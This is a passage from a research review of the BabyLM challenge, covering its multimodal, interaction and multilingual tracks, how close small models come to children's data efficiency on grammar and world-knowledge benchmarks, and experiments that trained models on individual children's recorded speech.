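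Olivia La Fiandra and colleagues compared model checkpoints directly with children and found that the order of learning differed. Children consistently produced "a" before "the", while the models learned "the" first. A model gains most from learning whatever is frequent and predictable, but a child may have other reasons to pick up a word.

### Images and teacher feedback

Children learn words while they see the things people talk about, and they get responses when they speak. Both could help explain why children need so little language, and the organizers created a track for each.

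The Multimodal track, for training with images, ran in 2024 and 2025. The organizers supplied 50 million words of ordinary text and 50 million words of captions for 2.9 million images. Models were tested on both text and image tasks, such as answering questions about a photograph. No entry beat the baselines in 2024, so the organizers reused them in 2025. The only entry that year was BitMar, a compressed model meant to run on small devices. It scored 26.7 on the image tests, compared with 49.7 for the better baseline, and also trailed on the text tests.

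The baselines give little sign that pictures help with language. Their NLP scores, 55.8 and 54.7, were about the same as the text-only GPT-2 baseline's, and their human-likeness scores were far lower. Their design also differs from GPT-2's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of images.

Two papers at the 2025 workshop did better than the contest entries. Bianca-Mihaela Ganescu and colleagues built a model that adjusts how much it draws on the image for each token, and it beat the baselines. Ece Takmaz and colleagues also report in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* that their image models outperformed earlier baselines, but still did worse than text-only models on text tests. Averaging the parameters of an image model with those of a text-only model recovered part of the lost performance.

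Ganescu and colleagues blame some of the poor results on the contest's set-up. The organizers supply images as lists of numbers from a fixed image-processing network, so entrants cannot train the visual and linguistic parts together from the start. Charpentier and colleagues accept this as a possible cause and are considering images with a more open licence, which teams could process themselves. The experiments so far therefore provide little evidence about whether images help a model whose image processing can adapt during training.

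In the Interaction track, teacher models had to come from an approved list, which included Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters. A teacher could generate text, correct the student or score its output, but could not expose its internal probabilities, which ruled out the kind of distillation BabyLlama used in 2023. The student could receive at most 100 million words, including the teacher's, and generate at most 100 million of its own.

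The organizers' baseline was a GPT-2 student model that learned from a Llama teacher model's corrections. Given the first half of a passage, the student generated a continuation, which the teacher rewrote to be grammatical, coherent and relevant. The student was then trained on the corrected passage, and afterwards trained to prefer the teacher's version to its own.

Choshen and colleagues state that no Interaction entry outperformed the models in the Strict track. This is true of the best entries' NLP scores, which were 54.4 for BLM in Interaction and 58.4 for the diffusion model in Strict. The GPT-2 baseline, which had no teacher, also outscored BLM, with 55.4. On human-likeness, however, BLM scored 20.8, slightly higher than the 20.4 of CLASS-IT, the Strict winner.

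The standard tests may miss what models learn from feedback. Francesca Padovani and colleagues trained a model to prefer suitable replies in conversations between children and their carers. It got better at choosing them, but its BLiMP and EWoK scores did not change. BLM's gains, after fewer than a million tokens of interaction, were also mainly in telling coherent stories and entity tracking.

Success with a teacher model is also weaker evidence on the contest's central question of what a model can learn from 100 million words. A Llama teacher has learned from trillions of tokens, and its scores and corrections can pass some of that knowledge to the student, but the rules count only the words exchanged between them.

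### The 2026 round

For 2026 the organizers closed the Multimodal and Interaction tracks because results were weak and entries were few. Teams may now use images and teacher models in the Strict and Strict-Small tracks, within the usual word limits. Words the student model generates during training count toward its exposures. The exposure cap and the checkpoints remain.

Teams that use the official corpus get the cleaned version. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the human-likeness tests no longer include the invented words, only reading times and age of acquisition. The hidden task was the English part of Global PIQA.

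A new Multilingual track covers English, Dutch and Chinese. Dutch is closely related to English and uses the same alphabet, while Chinese differs in both respects, so the organizers can study how much knowledge of one language helps with another. The text comes from BabyBabelLM, a collection in 45 languages. Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues (2026) aimed to gather as much content in each language as 100 million English words would hold.

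Teams choose their own mixture of languages, up to the equivalent of 100 million words. Word counts alone are a poor measure because written Chinese does not put spaces between words, so the organizers adjust them by the "byte premium", the storage a language needs for a given content relative to English. The premium is 1.05 for Dutch and 0.99 for Chinese, so 100 megabytes of English correspond to about 105 megabytes of Dutch and 99 of Chinese.

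*Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes a model that ranked first in the Multilingual track when it was submitted. With the hidden tasks included, it averaged 52.4, compared with 45.9 for the organizers' baseline. To prepare the training text, Edman and Fraser joined short passages into blocks of 512 words. A language model, Qwen2.5, then shortened each English block to at most 200 words, removing fillers and repetition, and translated the result into Dutch and Chinese. Each example contains the same content in all three languages, in varying order, so the model being trained can use one version to predict the next. These examples took up only about two thirds of the word budget, so Edman and Fraser filled the rest with English blocks that were neither shortened nor translated.

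The table shows the average score without the hidden tasks after each change.

| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Organizers' baseline | 38.9 |
| Edman and Fraser's model on unprocessed text | 39.5 |
| Short passages joined into blocks | 45.8 |
| Blocks also shortened and translated | 48.5 |
| Network about four times as large | 49.3 |
| Single characters as tokens | 50.2 |

More than half of the gain came from joining passages, which needs no outside model. Joining passages helped mainly with fine-tuned tasks, where the English average rose from 29.1 to 41.0. On tests without fine-tuning, the English score fell from 57.8 to 55.4 and the Dutch score from 59.9 to 58.2, while the Chinese score rose from 51.9 to 52.2. The losses in English and Dutch are consistent with the 2023 round, where short passages worked well.

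The larger network also needed LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts how much the parameters can change. With ordinary fine-tuning, it overfitted the labelled examples and its average dropped to 36.2. Because Qwen2.5 wrote much of the training text, the final result does not show what a model could learn from 100 million words of natural language alone.

In Strict-Small, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) tests whether computation can replace parameters. The model passes its input through the same layers repeatedly, so it needs only 12 million parameters. It scored 71.2 on BLiMP, nearly matching a GPT-BERT baseline with 31 million parameters (71.7) and beating a GPT-2 baseline with 124 million (65.2). On EWoK, all three scored between 49% and 51%, which is no better than guessing.

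A separate contest for Chinese took place in 2026, with tracks for language understanding, cognitive modelling and knowledge of Chinese characters. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports 28 models from 18 teams. Some of the models had very similar scores for cognitive modelling. The winner of that track scored 33.96, while four models ranked between fifth and ninth overall scored from 33.11 to 33.67.

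## How close the models come to human data efficiency

After the first round, Warstadt and colleagues wrote that no model had reached human level, but that one probably would "very soon, possibly within the next few years". Their main evidence was BLiMP, where the best model of 2023 scored about 3 points below people. In 2024 GPT-BERT scored 86.1%, about 2.5 points below the human score of roughly 88.6%.

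The human score looks low for people judging their own language. It measures how often one person's choice matched the test's label, so lapses of attention and disputable items presumably lower it. It also comes from the full test, while the contest omits items with words that are rare in the training text. The 2.5-point gap is small enough for these differences to matter.

Warstadt and colleagues argue that high BLiMP scores reflect real grammatical generalizations, because the benchmark's sentence pairs copy a method that linguists and cognitive scientists invented to reveal knowledge of syntax. They anticipate the objection that BLiMP may not measure human-level competence at all, and have some sympathy with it.

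ELC-BERT's score of 85% on BLiMP is good evidence that the models know some grammar. It is less helpful for judging data efficiency, because Llama 2 scored only 84% in the same evaluation after training on 2 trillion tokens, 20,000 times as much text. BLiMP can therefore hardly measure how much the extra text helps.

BLiMP scores do rise with more training data at smaller scales. GPT-BERT scored 81.2% with 10 million words and 86.1% with 100 million, a gain of about five points for ten times the text. At that rate it would need about 320 million words to match human accuracy. But RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT trained on about 30 billion words, reached only 87%, so scores probably level off before that point.

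### Did ELC-BERT beat models trained on trillions of words?

According to the abstract of the 2023 findings, the winning entries outperformed "models trained on trillions of words". Only one model in the comparison fits that description, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The organizers ran it and RoBERTa on the contest's tests as skylines, meaning models trained on far more data than the rules allow.

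| Test | Weight | ELC-BERT | Llama 2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 50%, with supplement | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| BLiMP supplement | (included above) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| GLUE | 30% | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| MSGS | 20% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Overall | | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

ELC-BERT leads Llama 2 by 0.03 overall, but only because of MSGS. Its 0.21 advantage on that test, weighted at 20%, adds 0.042 to the lead. The two grammar tests together add about 0.006, and GLUE subtracts 0.018. Without MSGS, Llama 2 would lead ELC-BERT by about 0.015 and RoBERTa would lead it by about 0.01. ELC-BERT's lead over the skylines therefore depends on the exact weights, although its win in its track did not.

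The MSGS figure is also hard to interpret because the organizers list 0.47 for ELC-BERT, while Charpentier and Samuel reported −0.26 for it in their comparison with plain LTG-BERT. The two averages probably cover different subtasks or training runs. Even so, a claim about trillions of words should not depend on this one number.

On GLUE, Llama 2 was only prompted with each task, while the small models were fine-tuned, yet Llama 2 scored six points higher. RoBERTa is a fairer comparison because it was also fine-tuned, and it beat ELC-BERT by only one point despite training on a corpus about 300 times as large. This one-point gap is better evidence of data efficiency than the overall score, although fine-tuning may hide some of what RoBERTa gained from its larger corpus. Charpentier and colleagues found that by 2025, when the challenge capped repeated passes over the training data, some entries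 matched a Llama model on BLiMP, but the entries still scored below both Llama and humans on GLUE.

The size of Llama 2's data advantage over ELC-BERT depends on whether repeats are counted. Llama 2's corpus was about 20,000 times as large, but ELC-BERT trained on about 44 billion words counting repeats, and Llama 2 on only about 45 times as many. Corpus size matters to an engineer who has run out of text, but counting repeats is more relevant to a comparison with children, since a child hears most utterances once.

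### What 100 million words have not taught

The models do much worse on tests of world knowledge than on tests of grammar. When the world-knowledge test EWoK was added to the contest in 2024, most entries scored close to 50%, the level of guessing, and the best score was GPT-BERT's 58.4%. Many teams with masked models had at first reported 60 to 70%. Mueller and colleagues traced this to the testing software, which by default picked the first option when a model gave both exactly the same probability. This evidently favoured the right answer. After the organizers changed the software to break ties at random, most models scored between 50 and 60%. The change made no such difference on the other tests.

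Mueller and colleagues suggest that the training text may lack the knowledge that EWoK tests, or that current networks learn linguistic patterns more easily than relations between concepts or physical properties. If the text lacks the facts, a low score is weak evidence of poor data efficiency, because a child would not learn them from the same words either. Children can learn such facts by seeing, for example, that a piano ends up on the other side of them when they turn around.

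The baselines also did no better than chance on GLUE when prompted without fine-tuning. A child can often join a new game after a short explanation, and fine-tuned GLUE scores do not measure this kind of learning.

Conversation also requires a sense of what a cooperative speaker would say. The philosopher Paul Grice described this with maxims, such as to be truthful, relevant and no wordier than necessary. If someone asks where the milk is, "I like milk" is grammatical but breaks the maxim of relevance. In *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?*, Askari and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could tell replies that follow the maxims from those that violate them. According to Charpentier and colleagues' summary, performance improved with scale, but models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children.

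A higher benchmark score also does not make a model a better match for human language processing. Steuer and colleagues, who won an award in the first round, found that models' benchmark performance did not correlate with how well they predicted psycholinguistic data, which are measurements of people as they process language.

Grammar remains the area where the small models do best, and BLiMP is not the only evidence for this. *BabyLM's First Constructions* (Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain, 2025) examined masked models from the 2024 round. The study draws on construction grammar, a theory in which children learn pairings of form and meaning from the statistics of what they hear. Some constructions look the same on the surface but differ in meaning. In "she was so happy that she cried", the happiness causes the crying, while in "she was so happy that she had won", the winning causes the happiness.

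Rozner and colleagues used causal interventions to test whether constructions shape a model's predictions. They found that the models had learned a varied set of constructions, including hard cases that look the same on the surface. Models that represented constructions better also scored higher on the BabyLM tests, but this is only a correlation, and a generally better model would probably do well on both. The study examines the models' predictions differently from BLiMP but also finds that 100 million words are enough to learn a good deal of grammar.

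### Is the comparison with children fair?

Much of the criticism of language models as models of children concerns how much data they train on. Warstadt and colleagues cite Warstadt and Bowman (2022) for the view that data quantity is the most egregious advantage models have over people, and list Frank (2023) among those who raise the same objection. Warstadt and Bowman also argue for removing such advantages because the more a model resembles a child, the more likely a controlled experiment on the model is to tell us something about the child. Wilcox and colleagues set the same condition in *Bigger is not always better* for using models as evidence in the dispute about innate grammar.

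Even when a model and a child receive the same number of words, several other differences remain, and some of them favour the child. Caroline Rowland, quoted in the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, argues that children learn language quickly because their learning is embodied and social. They crawl towards toys, put things in their mouths and point at what interests them, and they adapt how they learn in response. A BabyLM model cannot influence which text comes next in its corpus, except in the few entries that select their own text or interact with a teacher model.

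It is less clear how much each of these advantages matters. Mueller and colleagues note that blind children learn language largely without trouble, so sight cannot be necessary, though it may speed learning up. Children learn nouns more easily than verbs, and concrete nouns more easily than abstract ones, arguably because they can see what the easier words refer to. In the contest, neither images nor teacher feedback has given models a clear advantage, but that may be because the methods for using them are poor.

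In other respects the models' task is easier than a child's. Their text has spaces between the words and one spelling for each, while a child has to find words in a stream of sound. Goriely and colleagues (2024) tested part of this difference in the second round by converting the training text into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. Models trained on phonemes did worse on BabyLM's text tests than models trained on standard tokens, so ordinary spelling seems to help with those tests. The phoneme models did better on tasks that require knowledge of sounds, such as recognizing a plausible invented word. They still had a clean transcription, without background noise or differences between voices.

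Models' other advantage over children is exact repetition, and the organizers have acted on it. Children do hear a great deal of near-repetition, because parents often say the same thing several times in slightly different words, a pattern researchers call a variation set. Haga and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 paraphrase sentences spoken to children and mixed these artificial variation sets into the training text. Changing the proportion of variation sets could improve results, but exactly how the proportion affected them was unclear. The paraphrases also came from a much larger model than the ones being trained. Still, the result suggests that children may get from rewording some of what models get from repeated epochs.

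### Models trained on one child's experience

Some researchers outside the contest have tried to make the comparison fairer by recording what particular children see and hear. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech from a head-mounted camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings cover less than 1% of the child's waking time in that period, assuming twelve waking hours a day. The network learned to link many everyday words with the things they refer to.

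However, Vong and colleagues trained their model on transcripts instead of the sound of the speech, as *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026) points out. Current models also still have difficulty learning from recordings like these. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) cites research showing that models trained on curated images and text from the web generalize poorly to video from head-mounted cameras, where speech often has little to do with what is in view. In its assessment, children learn to connect words with the world better than the best large multimodal models do.

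In November 2026, Anastasia Kuznetsova-Fantoni of the Russian science magazine *N + 1* reported on a study in *Science* in which researchers trained language models on audio recordings from infants' first thousand days. The laboratory, number of children and model design match those in *The Richness of Experience*, a March preprint by Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026). The team recorded 12 to 14 hours a day in fifteen American homes and has so far analysed recordings from eight, which contain between 6 and 27 million words per child.

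Raviv and colleagues trained a separate model for each child, starting from random values. One part of the model divides the speech into 20-millisecond slices and learns to sort them into 512 kinds of sound. A second part learns to predict the next sound from the previous ones. The model receives the speech in the order the child heard it. After each day, it also trains again on a sample from earlier days, drawn more often from recent ones. A word counts as learned once the model has confidently predicted its sounds fifteen times.

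The models discovered sounds that covered 36 to 38 of the 39 English phonemes. The researchers also compared the models' vocabularies with parents' monthly reports of which words on a standard list their child knew. On average, a model reached each stage of vocabulary growth within 22 days of the child.

The headline about audio recordings needs qualifying, because the models learned from clean artificial speech. The researchers used software to transcribe the recordings and a speech synthesizer to read the transcripts aloud. Other systems had therefore already separated the voices from the noise and identified the words, which is a good part of the problem an infant faces.

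The close match with each child is also less impressive than it looks. Raviv and colleagues adjusted the learning rate, the amount of replay and the number of words processed between updates separately for each child. They describe a child's vocabulary growth with two numbers, the age at which the child knows half the words and the steepness of the curve. Three adjustable settings leave a lot of room to fit two numbers, and even so the models only partly captured differences in steepness. Predicting the sounds of "ball" also shows less than knowing what a ball is, which is what the parents reported.

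### Repetition as a substitute for new speech

The Princeton experiments also measured how far extra computation can make up for limited data. Raviv and colleagues varied how many times a model trained on the speech heard by one child, whom they call Coral. Coral heard about 10 million words a year. With one to five passes through the speech, the model struggled to learn words. About 25 to 30 passes were enough, and more brought little benefit. That number is two and a half to three times BabyLM's limit of ten epochs, but about a fifteenth of what ELC-BERT used.

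They also trained the model on smaller shares of each day's speech:

| Share of Coral's daily speech | Result at 24 months |
|---|---|
| 10% | None of the 649 words on the standard list |
| 30% | 80 words on the list |
| 50% | About 19% of the full vocabulary, on and off the list |
| 70% | About 90% of the list words learned with all the speech |

Replay helped the model use its input, but in this set-up it could not make up for losing half of the speech. The loss affected rare words most, as expected, because a model needs to encounter a word several times in different sentences. The requirement of fifteen correct predictions may exaggerate the effect, because a rare word gets few chances to meet it. The runs also used data from only one small child, so they do not show whether replay would help as much on a corpus of 100 million words or more.

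By this measure, the model needed some 500 to 600 million word exposures to learn the vocabulary that Coral learned from about 20 million words in two years. Raviv and colleagues compare the extra exposures to the brain's replay of memories during sleep, so they would not count them as a departure from how children learn. The BabyLM organizers' argument for capping repetition implies that they are a departure. The experiment shows that this kind of network needs the repetition, but not that a sleeping child replays the day's speech word for word.
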